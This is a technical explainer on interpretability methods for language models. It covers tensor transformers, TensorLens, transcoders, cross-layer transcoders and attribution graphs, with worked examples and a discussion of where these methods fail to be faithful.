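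The lack of progress is weaker evidence than it would be in a larger field. Riggs guessed in early 2026 that four or five people worked on this full time, and *Tensor Methods for Language Models* counts only a handful of works analysing this kind of structure in language models.

Riggs and Dooms have proposed starting with simple languages whose rules are known. In spring 2026, they invited applicants to a project that trains tensor transformers on text generated from explicit rules. In one example, "alice" is followed by "sees" 70% of the time, "helps" 20% and "finds" 10%. Another rule makes "at" follow "big" if "beach" appeared a few words earlier. Researchers can then check whether a method recovers the rules from the weights.

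In a two-layer model without MLPs, the table that links each token directly to the next one clearly shows the word-pair statistics, but the longer-range rules are harder to read. Of four such rules, two appear in one head's attention table as positive entries and two as negative ones. The negative entries still raise the correct word's score, because the head multiplies a negative attention weight by a negative copying effect. Someone who read only the attention table would wrongly conclude that those two rules lower the score.

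Toy languages can show whether a method finds patterns researchers already know how to describe, but they are less suited to showing whether it would find unfamiliar ones, which a model trained on real text may well contain. Riggs and Dooms plan to add nested brackets, longer dependencies and other patterns taken from existing datasets.

### An ordinary transformer as one linear map

In *TensorLens*, Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) apply tensors to existing transformers, with softmax, standard MLPs and layer normalization in place. They run the model on one text and replace each part with a linear map that gives the same output on that text. The attention patterns and normalization factors become fixed numbers, and each neuron becomes a multiplication by the ratio of its output to its input. Multiplying these maps produces a single linear map from the input to the output of the whole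 model.

The earlier neuron turned two contributions of 0.7 into an output of 0.4, so its ratio is 0.4/1.4, or 2/7, and the linear map assigns 0.2 to each path. These values correctly add up to 0.4. But if one path were removed, the map would predict an output of 0.2, while the neuron would output 0.

The map therefore has to be recomputed for every input, whereas the polynomial of a tensor transformer stays the same for all of them. Atad and colleagues prove a limit on the error from reusing a map on a slightly different input, but the limit is loose because it equals the entire change in the model's real output plus another term. Predicting that the output would not change would give an error no larger than the change itself.

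The map is also very large. It links every dimension at every input position to every dimension at every output position, so a text of 128 tokens in a model with 768 dimensions needs about 9.7 billion entries. To make it readable, Atad and colleagues reduce it to one number for each pair of positions. In one version, these numbers are the amounts each input token contributes to the score of a chosen output token, and they add up exactly to that score, apart from bias terms. The result covers the whole path from input to output, including the MLPs, but it no longer shows how much each layer or head contributed.

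To test whether these numbers identify the tokens that matter, Atad and colleagues hid up to 30% of the input, starting with the parts each method ranked highest, and measured how much the model's final representation changed. On the image model DeiT-Base, the better of their two versions scored above 0.82, while eight existing ways of combining attention patterns all scored below 0.6. On the language model BERT-Base, the scores were 0.158 and below 0.09. The advantage was less clear for models that generate text, such as Pythia-1B.

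The maps do carry over to some related inputs. For Pythia-1B, Atad and colleagues averaged the maps from three examples of a relation, such as the one between a teacher and a school, and applied the average to new inputs, such as a doctor. For most relations, the averaged map matched the model's own answer more often than an earlier linear method did. For a few, including the typical age of people in an occupation, both methods did little better than random guessing.

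## Cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers can extend path expansion through the MLPs of an existing model by replacing each MLP with a transcoder, a wide and sparsely active substitute. Tensor networks, by contrast, require training a new model. Many of a transcoder's units have meanings that people can recognise. Each unit still has a threshold, but once researchers freeze the attention patterns, everything between one unit and the next is linear, so contributions add up again.

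### Per-layer transcoders

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on GPT-2 small and two larger models. For an MLP input x, a transcoder computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

output = Vz + b′

Each number in z is the activation of one feature. The feature's row of W, its encoder vector, determines what the feature responds to. Its column of V, the decoder vector, is what the feature adds to the residual stream when it is active. Training minimises

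‖MLP(x) − output‖² + λ × (sum of the activations)

The first part penalises bad imitation, and the second pushes most activations to zero. Raising λ leaves fewer features active but makes the imitation worse.

One feature's contribution to a later one at the same token position is then the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. When an attention head carries the information from another position, the contribution also includes the head's attention weight and OV matrix. Ordinary sparse autoencoders don't allow this calculation, because one feature's effect on another passes through all the neurons of the MLPs in between.

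To find a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from one feature, find its largest contributors, then find the largest contributors to each of those, keeping only the strongest paths at every step. They tested the method by trying to work out what a feature responds to without reading any text that activates it. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the strongest paths led back to semicolons, an opening bracket, surnames and years. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in citations with several references, and confirmed this by checking the texts that activate it.

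They also revisited the Greater-Than task, in which the model completes a year. A handful of transcoder features in one late MLP recovered most of the original performance, and it took many more neurons to match that. Adding more features did not always help, though. Performance fell sharply when they added the 24th-ranked feature, which raised the scores of all years about equally.

### Chains of near-identical features

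A circuit made from one transcoder per layer tends to repeat similar features. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which it should complete with "Denmark". With per-layer transcoders, the circuit contained a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features.

One likely cause is that the residual stream grows from layer to layer, exponentially in many models. Each layer reads the stream after normalization divides it by its overall size, so information that an early layer wrote gets weaker unless later layers write it again. For example, a component of size 1 is a tenth of a stream of size 10 but only a fortieth of a stream of size 40. Each layer that restores the component needs a feature to do so, and each of those features adds another link to the chain.

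These links give a reader no new information, and they break easily. If the transcoder at one layer lacks the Copenhagen feature, the reader can't trace it back past that layer to the input.

### One feature, many output layers

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets a single feature do the work of the whole chain. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. Ameisen and colleagues compute the activations at layer ℓ from the stream x(ℓ):

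a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W(ℓ) x(ℓ))

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. The CLT's imitation of the MLP output at layer ℓ then adds up what the features at that layer and all earlier ones write there:

ŷ(ℓ) = V(1→ℓ) a(1) + V(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + V(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

A Copenhagen feature that reads at layer 1 can therefore supply "Copenhagen" to the MLP outputs at layers 2, 3 and 4 as well, so those layers don't each need a new feature for it.

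The training loss adds two sums, one over layers and one over all features i:

Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c × ‖Vᵢ‖ × aᵢ)

Here y(ℓ) is the true MLP output, ‖Vᵢ‖ is the length of all the feature's decoder vectors joined into one, and c and λ are constants the researchers choose. Including ‖Vᵢ‖ keeps the penalty from being small when a feature has a tiny activation but huge decoder vectors. The function tanh rises almost in proportion to small inputs and levels off at 1. If c × ‖Vᵢ‖ is 1, tanh gives about 0.1 for an activation of 0.1 and about 1 for activations of both 3 and 10. The penalty is therefore close to a count of active features, whereas the penalty in the per-layer transcoders would be a hundred times larger for an activation of 10 than for one of 0.1.

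The extra decoder vectors increase the compute needed to train a CLT. Ameisen and colleagues worked with an 18-layer research model that has no MLP in its first layer, so its CLT has 17 layers. The number of decoder vectors per feature falls from 17 in the first of these layers to one in the last, with an average of nine. With the same training compute, CLTs still matched per-layer transcoders on some measures and beat them on others, because they needed far fewer features to reach the same performance. Training a CLT with 5 million features on Google's Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters, would take an estimated 3,844 hours on a single H100, a standard data-centre chip.

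### Running the replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues replace every MLP with the CLT and call the result a replacement model. It keeps the original attention heads, which recompute their patterns as usual. The team trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for the 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
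|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest CLT | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The replacement model for the 18-layer network predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The researchers kept only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, which includes easier tokens. Still, the result shows that an average error of 11.5% is a poor guide to how closely the whole model matches the original, because errors at each layer change the inputs to later features.

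### Repairing the errors on one prompt

A model that gives a different answer half the time is a poor basis for explaining the original. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and save its attention patterns, its normalization factors and the output of every MLP.
2. Fix the attention patterns and normalization factors at those values.
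3. At every layer and token position, add the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's imitation as a constant.

For example, if an MLP's true output is 5 and the CLT gives 4.4, the constant is 0.6, and the next layer receives 5 as it should. Every activation and output score now matches the original exactly. This match is not evidence for the explanation, because a CLT that learned nothing would match too, with the constants supplying the entire output. The relevant measure is how much of the output the constants supply.

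Fixing the attention patterns, as Elhage and colleagues did in attention-only models, turns a feature's input before its threshold into a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error constants. But it does not explain why the model attends where it does.

### Edges

An attribution graph displays these contributions. Its nodes are the active features at each token position, the tokens of the prompt, the errors, and the likeliest next tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. The edge from a feature s to a later feature t has the weight

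A(s→t) = a(s) × Σ v(s,ℓ) · J(ℓ→t) w(t)

where the sum runs over the layers ℓ from the one where s reads to the one just before t reads. The symbols stand for the following:

- a(s) is the activation of s on this prompt.
- v(s,ℓ) is the vector that s writes at layer ℓ, per unit of activation.
- w(t) is the encoder vector of t.
- J(ℓ→t) is a matrix that carries w(t) back to layer ℓ at the position of s, through every combination of attention heads and skipped layers.

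The weight is the source feature's activation times the total match between its outputs and what the target reads. Suppose s has activation 2 and writes at two layers before t. If those outputs match what t reads by 0.3 and 0.2, the edge has weight 2 × (0.3 + 0.2) = 1.

The matrix J contains the sum over paths described in the section on attention-only transformers, restricted to paths that touch no MLP. Calculating derivatives backwards from t through the original model, with the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization factors held constant, gives this sum without listing the paths. One backward pass gives all the edges into t, so the total computation grows in proportion to the number of active features.

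An unpruned graph has millions of edges because so many features are active. With 235 active features per token, a 20-token prompt to Haiku has about 4,700 feature nodes, which form about 11 million pairs. Many of these pairs can't connect, because a feature affects only later layers at the same or later token positions.

### Summing over all paths with a matrix inverse

A feature with a weak direct edge to the output can still matter to it through other features. Ten layers with 100 active features each would have 10^20 paths that pass through one feature in every layer, which is too many to list. So Ameisen and colleagues add up the strength of all paths with one operation on a matrix that has a row and a column for each node.

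Take a graph with a token, a feature and an output, in which error nodes supply part of the input. The feature receives 3 from the token and 2 from an error. The output receives 2 from the token, −5 from the feature and 3 from an error. The first step is to drop the minus signs and divide each node's inputs by their total. The feature then gets 0.6 of its input from the token, and the output gets 0.2 from the token and 0.5 from the feature. Leaving the errors aside, these shares form a matrix N, with a row for each receiving node:

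| N | From token | From feature | From output |
|---|---|---|---|
| To token | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| To feature | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| To output | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |

N contains the paths with one edge. Multiplying N by itself gives those with two edges, and here the only one runs from the token through the feature to the output, with strength 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. There are no paths with three edges, so N³ is zero. The total influence is

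N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

where I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula works like the sum 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r) for ordinary numbers. Inverting I − N gives

| (I − N)⁻¹ | From token | From feature | From output |
|---|---|---|---|
| To token | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| To feature | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| To output | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The entry from token to output is 0.5, which is the direct 0.2 plus the indirect 0.3. For the ten layers of 100 features, the same calculation needs a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix instead of a list of 10^20 paths.

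This total measures how much passes along the paths, not their net effect. In the example, the token raises the output by 2 directly and lowers it by 3 through the feature. The net effect is −1, but both paths count as positive influence. Strong paths that nearly cancel, like those Liu and colleagues found, would therefore rank as important by influence score.

The scores partly predict what happens when features are removed from the original model. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn and recorded the change in later features. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph assigned to that pair of features. A feature's influence on the output also predicted the effect of removing it better than its direct edge or its activation did. However, these comparisons held attention fixed, and agreement between the local replacement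 model and the original gets worse over many layers.

### How much of a graph the features explain

The error nodes let us measure what a graph leaves unexplained. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens. In the three-node example it is 0.5, and the other half comes from errors, partly through the feature. The completeness score gives partial credit by averaging the explained share of each node's inputs, with more weight on influential nodes. Errors supply 0.3 of the output's input and 0.4 of the feature's, so the explained shares are 0.7 and 0.6. The feature has half the output's weight, so completeness is (0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6)/1.5, or about 0.67.

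Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs with per-layer transcoders on 260 prompts and found that the change to cross-layer features improved the scores more than any increase in the number of features. They illustrate the difference with graphs for single prompts, each made with 10 million features of one type or the other:

| | CLT | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length, analogy about capitals | 2.3 | 3.7 |
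| Completeness, "Examiner interviews are available via" | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score, same prompt | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The two types explain nearly the same share of each node's inputs but very different shares of the whole route. Path length can account for most of that difference. If features explain 0.80 of the input at every step, a path of 2.3 steps keeps 0.80^2.3, or about 0.60, of the influence. A path of 3.7 steps at 0.78 keeps about 0.40. The lengths and scores come from different prompts, so the close fit is partly luck, but the calculation shows why a small gap at each step becomes a serious one in a deep network. The CLT scores better mainly because its paths have fewer steps. If the original model takes the steps that the CLT skips, the CLT gets its better score by being less faithful to the model, as the next section discusses.

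### Pruning

To make a graph readable, Ameisen and colleagues discard most of it:

1. Rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the highest-ranked ones until they cover about 80% of the total.
2. Give each remaining edge a score, which is its share of the target's input times the target's influence on the output. Keep the highest-scoring edges until they cover about 98% of the total.

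This typically cuts nodes by a factor of ten and edges by a factor of 500, while completeness falls by about 20%. Discarded nodes count as errors in the completeness score. They chose the two percentages by hand. The next table shows how the first percentage affects the graph for "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG".

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
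|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 137 barely reduces how much it explains, but after that, smaller graphs explain noticeably less. Longer prompts need larger graphs, and a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

In the last reduction, the researchers manually merge features that play similar roles into groups called supernodes. For example, in a similar prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts and letter cases. All three contribute to the same later features, because only the word's first letter matters here. The final diagram has one path for each of the last three words. Each path leads to features that promote that word's initial in the right position in the acronym, and these features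 lead to a supernode for saying "DAG".

None of the automatic clustering methods they tried produced all the groups they needed. They also did not measure how much of the model's behaviour the final diagrams explain, because they had deliberately left out necessary but uninteresting parts. The completeness scores above therefore apply to the pruned graphs, not to the diagrams most readers see.

### 36 + 59

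Addition is the most thoroughly checked published example. Given "calc: 36+59=", Haiku answers 95. There are only 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, so Ameisen and colleagues could plot each feature's activation for every pair. Within this task, the plot completely describes what the feature responds to. For example, a feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal stripe.

The graph shows several calculations that run side by side:

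1. At the two numbers, some features represent the last digit (6 and 9), others the exact number, and others a rough size.
2. At the equals sign, "lookup table" features respond to combinations. One is active when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9. Others combine rough sizes, such as a number around 30 with one around 59.
3. Sum features turn these combinations into properties of the answer. The digits give a sum that ends in 5, and the rough sizes give a sum near 92.
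4. Features for sums that end in 95 combine the two, and the model outputs 95.

The method of carrying the one, which schools teach, does not appear. Until the last few layers, almost no feature represents the full answer.

The graph also shows why the model needs the second step. Before its threshold, a feature's input is a sum of one contribution from each number. A feature for "the sum is 5" that took its input directly from the numbers would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But the inputs for those two problems add up to the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because each pair of problems uses the same four numbers in the same places. If the inputs for both correct problems exceed the threshold, the input for at least one of the wrong ones must exceed it too. A general sum feature therefore can't be computed directly from the two numbers. The lookup features supply the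 missing step, so the two layers together do something that no single layer of such features could do.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the account by reversing the sign of one supernode's activations at a time in Haiku itself. Reversing the features for a last digit of 6 suppressed the lookup feature for 6 and 9 and the features for sums that end in 5, but left the rough-size calculation mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. The match with 9 + 9 may be a coincidence, because reversing the features for a last digit of 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. Reversing the rough-size features disrupted the rough sum but didn't affect the last digit.

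Some of this agreement was guaranteed. When attention is frozen, changing a feature almost has to change the features it feeds directly, because the graph and the experiment use the same weights for that step. The informative results are further downstream, such as a wrong answer that keeps the correct tens digit. The separation between the two calculations is good evidence for the graph's broad layout, but not for its individual edge weights.

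Even for addition, the researchers mislabelled features when they relied on ordinary text. They first thought the lookup feature for 6 and 9 represented sums ending in 5, because a 5 often followed the text where the feature was active. The grid of 10,000 problems can expose such a mistake, but most topics have no equivalent.

### Nine case studies and a success rate

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of behaviour in Haiku. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The graph contains two routes to this answer. On one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". On the other, Dallas promotes "Austin" without going through Texas, as it would if the model had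 memorised the link between the two cities.

Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital. In a more convincing test, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas features had merely accompanied the answer, replacing them should not have produced California's capital.

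In another case, which concerns planning, Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. Changing them at the line break altered the last word, but the same change at any other position had no effect. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the CLT may have lacked the features.

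These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they add that even the successful studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is informal and depends on which prompts they chose and what they counted as satisfying. It is still the most useful single figure for judging the method, because replacement and completeness scores don't measure whether a person learned anything. A graph can score well even when the interesting step happens in an attention pattern, which the graph doesn't explain.

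Unlike the analysis behind the indirect-object circuit, this method works on any prompt, includes the MLPs, and doesn't start from a guess about the algorithm. But each graph covers only one next token on one prompt, whereas Wang and colleagues' circuit covered every sentence from 15 templates. Ameisen and colleagues' ideal is interpretable parts with interpretable connections that hold for all inputs, and they say their graphs fall short of it because the graphs hold only locally.

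### Open versions

Anthropic did not release its training code, so outside researchers have had to build their own. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) published *CLT-Forge*, a library that trains CLTs, labels their features automatically and produces attribution graphs. They used it to train a CLT on Llama-3.2-1B, an open 16-layer model with about a billion parameters. The CLT has 65,536 features per layer, about a million in total, and training it on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100 chips.

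Much of the work went into reducing memory and computation. Training reuses the original model's activations many times, and storing them would have taken about 20 terabytes. Rounding and compressing them reduced this to about 4 terabytes. The library also skips the decoder vectors of inactive features once few enough features are active. This matters more for CLTs than for per-layer transcoders because each CLT feature has more decoder vectors.

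On GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95, compared with 0.61 and 0.80 in the example from the 18-layer model. The higher scores don't show that these CLTs are better, because scores from different models and prompts are hard to compare. The CLTs explain only 70 to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs, and the published GPT-2 example uses a very simple prompt, "The opposite of 'large' is". Draye and colleagues also tried training for the replacement score itself instead of for low reconstruction error, but the results were unstable and noisy.

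The few applications outside Anthropic include Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, which checks the method's results against a mechanism researchers already understand, and a study of how models handle several languages. Draye and colleagues leave openly released CLTs for larger models and an explanation of attention patterns to future work. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) addresses attention patterns in GPT-2, using separate transcoders for the queries and keys, the values, and the MLPs so that features replace every part of each layer.

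Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from the goal that circuit tracing served. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team had mainly pursued a long-term agenda of fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. Over the past year, its priorities "shifted substantially" towards work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing model cognition at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey's reasons include the growing need to investigate why models misbehaved in particular incidents, and the more urgent need to monitor internal activations as newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Even a partial explanation of a network can help with both tasks.

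## What attribution graphs leave out and where they mislead

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which matches the original model on a single prompt, but only because added constants correct the errors of the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). When someone changes an activation, these constants keep their old values, and the CLT's features alone determine how the change spreads. If the change spreads differently in the original model, the two models use different mechanisms.

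### How errors grow with depth

Ameisen and colleagues tested this on the 18-layer model:

1. Run the original and the local replacement on the same prompt, with the attention patterns fixed in both.
2. Make the same change to both at one token position. The most realistic kind of change alters a feature in an earlier layer. The others add a random direction, or a direction that some feature reads.
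3. At every later layer, subtract the activations of the unchanged run, so that only the effect of the change remains.
4. Compare the effects in the two models by cosine similarity and by normalised squared error.

One layer after the change, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the error about 0.4. Even at the ideal length, a prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 has a squared error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 relative to the real effect, so most of the error at this stage is probably in the direction. For the largest CLT, the similarity one layer after the change ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the layer and the kind of change.

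The discrepancies compound over later layers. The directions of the effects diverge gradually, but their sizes can become very wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalization is responsible. In the original model, if a change doubles the residual stream, normalization divides by a number twice as large, so the next layer receives a vector of the usual size. The local replacement model still divides by the old number, so the next layer receives a vector twice the usual size.

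Cross-layer transcoders with more features reconstruct the MLP outputs more accurately, but they predicted the direction of a change's effects slightly worse and the size considerably worse. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities and lower squared error one layer after the change. In the largest per-layer transcoders, however, the error grew somewhat faster over the next several layers, perhaps because their paths have more steps.

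The experiments in the previous section, such as the one that turned "Austin" into "Sacramento", could succeed despite these results because they were a less demanding test. They changed whole groups of features and checked whether the effects went in the expected direction. The researchers often had to push features to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero did too little, and they usually reported the range of layers that gave the largest effect. A fully faithful graph would predict how any feature affects any other at any layer. Existing graphs do this reasonably well over a few layers but much worse over many, so a long chain in a graph is less reliable than its individual links.

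### A two-step computation that becomes one step

CLTs can also leave out steps. In the Copenhagen example, per-layer transcoders show Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two groups reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph does not show this mutual reinforcement. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT is unfaithful if the reinforcement also happens in the original model.

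Nobody knows the true steps in that case. To get a case with a known answer, a small team of researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand. It has four inputs, each either 1 (true) or −1 (false), and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

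and the second computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream. If a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1, the values in each pair differ, so e = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and h = 1, while f and g are 0. The second layer gives i = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which means true. If d were −1, the second pair would match, so h would be 0 and i would be 1 − 1 = 0.

The team trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity, none of its second-layer features was ever active. Eight features that read the original inputs did all the work. Four of them each recognised one of the four combinations that make the answer true, and wrote the final answer directly. For the input above, a detector of this kind could be

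ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3)

which equals 4 − 3 = 1 on that input and 0 on the other 15. The CLT had become a lookup table. In the real network, i depends entirely on e, f, g and h, so cutting the connection between the layers destroys the answer, but a graph made with this CLT would not contain that connection. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network kept the second step, and their second-layer features read only e, f, g and h.

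The sparsity penalty explains the shortcut. Following the network's own steps on this input takes three active features, for e, h and i, while the detector takes one. The detector has to write at both layers, but this adds little to the penalty, which depends on the length of all its decoder vectors joined into one. Two vectors of length 1 have a joint length of √2, or about 1.4, and nine have a joint length of 3. The tanh function makes the increase smaller still. Both versions reconstruct perfectly, so reconstruction error doesn't favor the one that follows the network's steps.

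A lookup table becomes impractical as the problem grows. With ten pairs of inputs instead of two, the network would need 21 neurons and the table would need 1,024 detectors. The team concedes that this could force a CLT to keep more of the real steps in a language model. But the penalty applies to active features, and a CLT with millions of features has room for many detectors that are rarely active.

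Responding to the result, one reader objected that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it makes wrong predictions on new inputs, and asked for an example with inputs other than 1 and −1. The team liked the idea but did not accept wrong predictions as the definition of unfaithfulness, because two different methods can agree on every input. An idealised table made only of the four detectors fails when a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, where the network computes e = 2 and i = 1 but all four detectors give 0. The trained CLT's exact weights differ from this table, so its output on that input may differ too.

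Another reader pointed out that one layer is enough to compute this function and asked whether it matters that the CLT uses only one. The team replied that the purpose of a CLT is to show how the original model solves the task, not to achieve perfect reconstruction, and that this model takes two steps.

### Signs of skipping in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

If the penalty favours early features in language models too, CLTs should have more active features in early layers than per-layer transcoders do. The team trained both on GPT-2 small with 10,000 features per layer. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders, which the team also trained jointly, had a similar number at every layer.

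They then compared existing transcoders for Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts. With per-layer transcoders, the contributions to the top prediction built up evenly over the layers, whereas with the CLT, nearly all of them came from features in the first two layers. This comparison is less controlled, because different groups trained the two sets.

Neither result proves that the CLTs skip real steps. A CLT is supposed to represent a persistent feature once, at the layer where it first appears, which also shifts activity towards early layers. A researcher could distinguish skipped steps from repeated features by blocking what one layer passes to the next. The behaviour should survive if the layers only repeat the same feature, but break if the later layer transforms what it receives.

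A single case from Gemma 2 2B gives more direct evidence. The model has memorised a common software licence and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In per-layer transcoders, two groups of features appear to produce this word, one that promotes forms of "sell" and one that promotes present-tense verbs in lists of such verbs. The second group was active at the expected places in 11 of 20 new texts containing verb lists, and in none of 20 control texts. Suppressing this group made the model predict "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

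The team found no counterpart to these verb features in the CLT. Its graph runs almost directly from the first two layers to "sell", as if the model had only memorised the text. In the per-layer graph, general grammar appears to produce much of the prediction, and memorisation adds a correction. The two graphs would therefore lead to different predictions about how the model handles an unfamiliar licence. The steering results favour the per-layer graph, but the team acknowledges that it could include steps the model doesn't take, since the model's true computation is unknown.

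A reader thought this showed only that one CLT had missed one feature. The team replied that the penalty encourages CLTs to miss middle-layer features, and said it was working on more cases. It had also suggested applying the penalty separately to each layer a feature writes to, so that nine decoder vectors of length 1 would count as 9 instead of 3. Another reader had tried this on Qwen 3 and seen little change in how active features were spread over the layers. Each feature could instead be limited to writing to the next five or so layers. This would also greatly reduce the compute needed for training, but features could still skip layers within that range.

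### Memorised examples and a known mechanism

Per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful as well. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives an example with a single layer that replaces each number in a list with its absolute value. The exact mechanism is

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned this solution easily. Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature for that input alone, although the original layer processes it like any other. The reason is again sparsity, since the true mechanism needs three active features for the repeated input and the memorised one needs only one.

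A small change to the input exposes the difference. Suppose the memorised feature computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds the result to the first three outputs. For the repeated input, those outputs are all correctly 1. But if x₁ rises to 1.1, all three outputs rise to 1.1, while in the original layer only the first one does.

Olah therefore tried penalising differences between the transcoder's derivatives and the original layer's. This removed the memorised feature, though the features for the three individual numbers remained slightly distorted. Matching the derivatives exactly may not be desirable in a real model, because superposition adds many small derivatives that have no useful meaning. Olah describes the note as preliminary, and the fix applies to one layer at a time.

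Olah suggests that having to match each layer's true output limits how far a set of transcoders can diverge from the network's computation, much as two sorting programs are probably the same if their memory matches after every operation. The Boolean network shows that this safeguard can fail when features can write across layers. Its cross-layer transcoder (CLT) matched the outputs of both layers but computed the second without using the first.

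Goodfire looked for similar discrepancies in a language model by applying a CLT to the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small. Hanna and colleagues had found MLP neurons for this task that favour years above a cutoff, and the cutoff moves with the year in the prompt. Goodfire built a graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and then varied the year.

Many of the most influential features were relevant, but few behaved like those neurons. The top feature for one likely answer promoted years above 12, and especially above 60, almost regardless of the year in the prompt, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Another feature contributed only when the prompt's year was between 6 and 14, and another only when it was 11. One fairly influential feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task required. Another feature promoted even numbers after odd ones. In ordinary text, it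 was active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "pros and cons".

The narrow features look like entries in a lookup table. A sparsity penalty could encourage such features, but Goodfire did not test whether it did. Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt, whereas Hanna and colleagues combined many. Goodfire also measured each feature's effect on the output in isolation. Either choice could make the circuit look messier than it is.

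### Causes that have no node

Some influences do not appear in a graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software, scrambling the letters and capitals in the request, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which have no incoming edges, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the output. Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a graph would have to show that the "can't answer" features are off and what turned them off. Ameisen and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin". This works if the researcher already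 suspects what to compare; otherwise, there are tens of millions of inactive features to consider.

### Frozen attention

The largest omission is why attention heads attend where they do. A graph shows only what a head carried from one position to another. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt" mattered. Elhage and colleagues had explained that matching step in a two-layer model, so attribution graphs explain less on this prompt than the earlier method does.

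Attribution graphs have the same problem with multiple-choice questions. When asked in what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer to the letter B in the question but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

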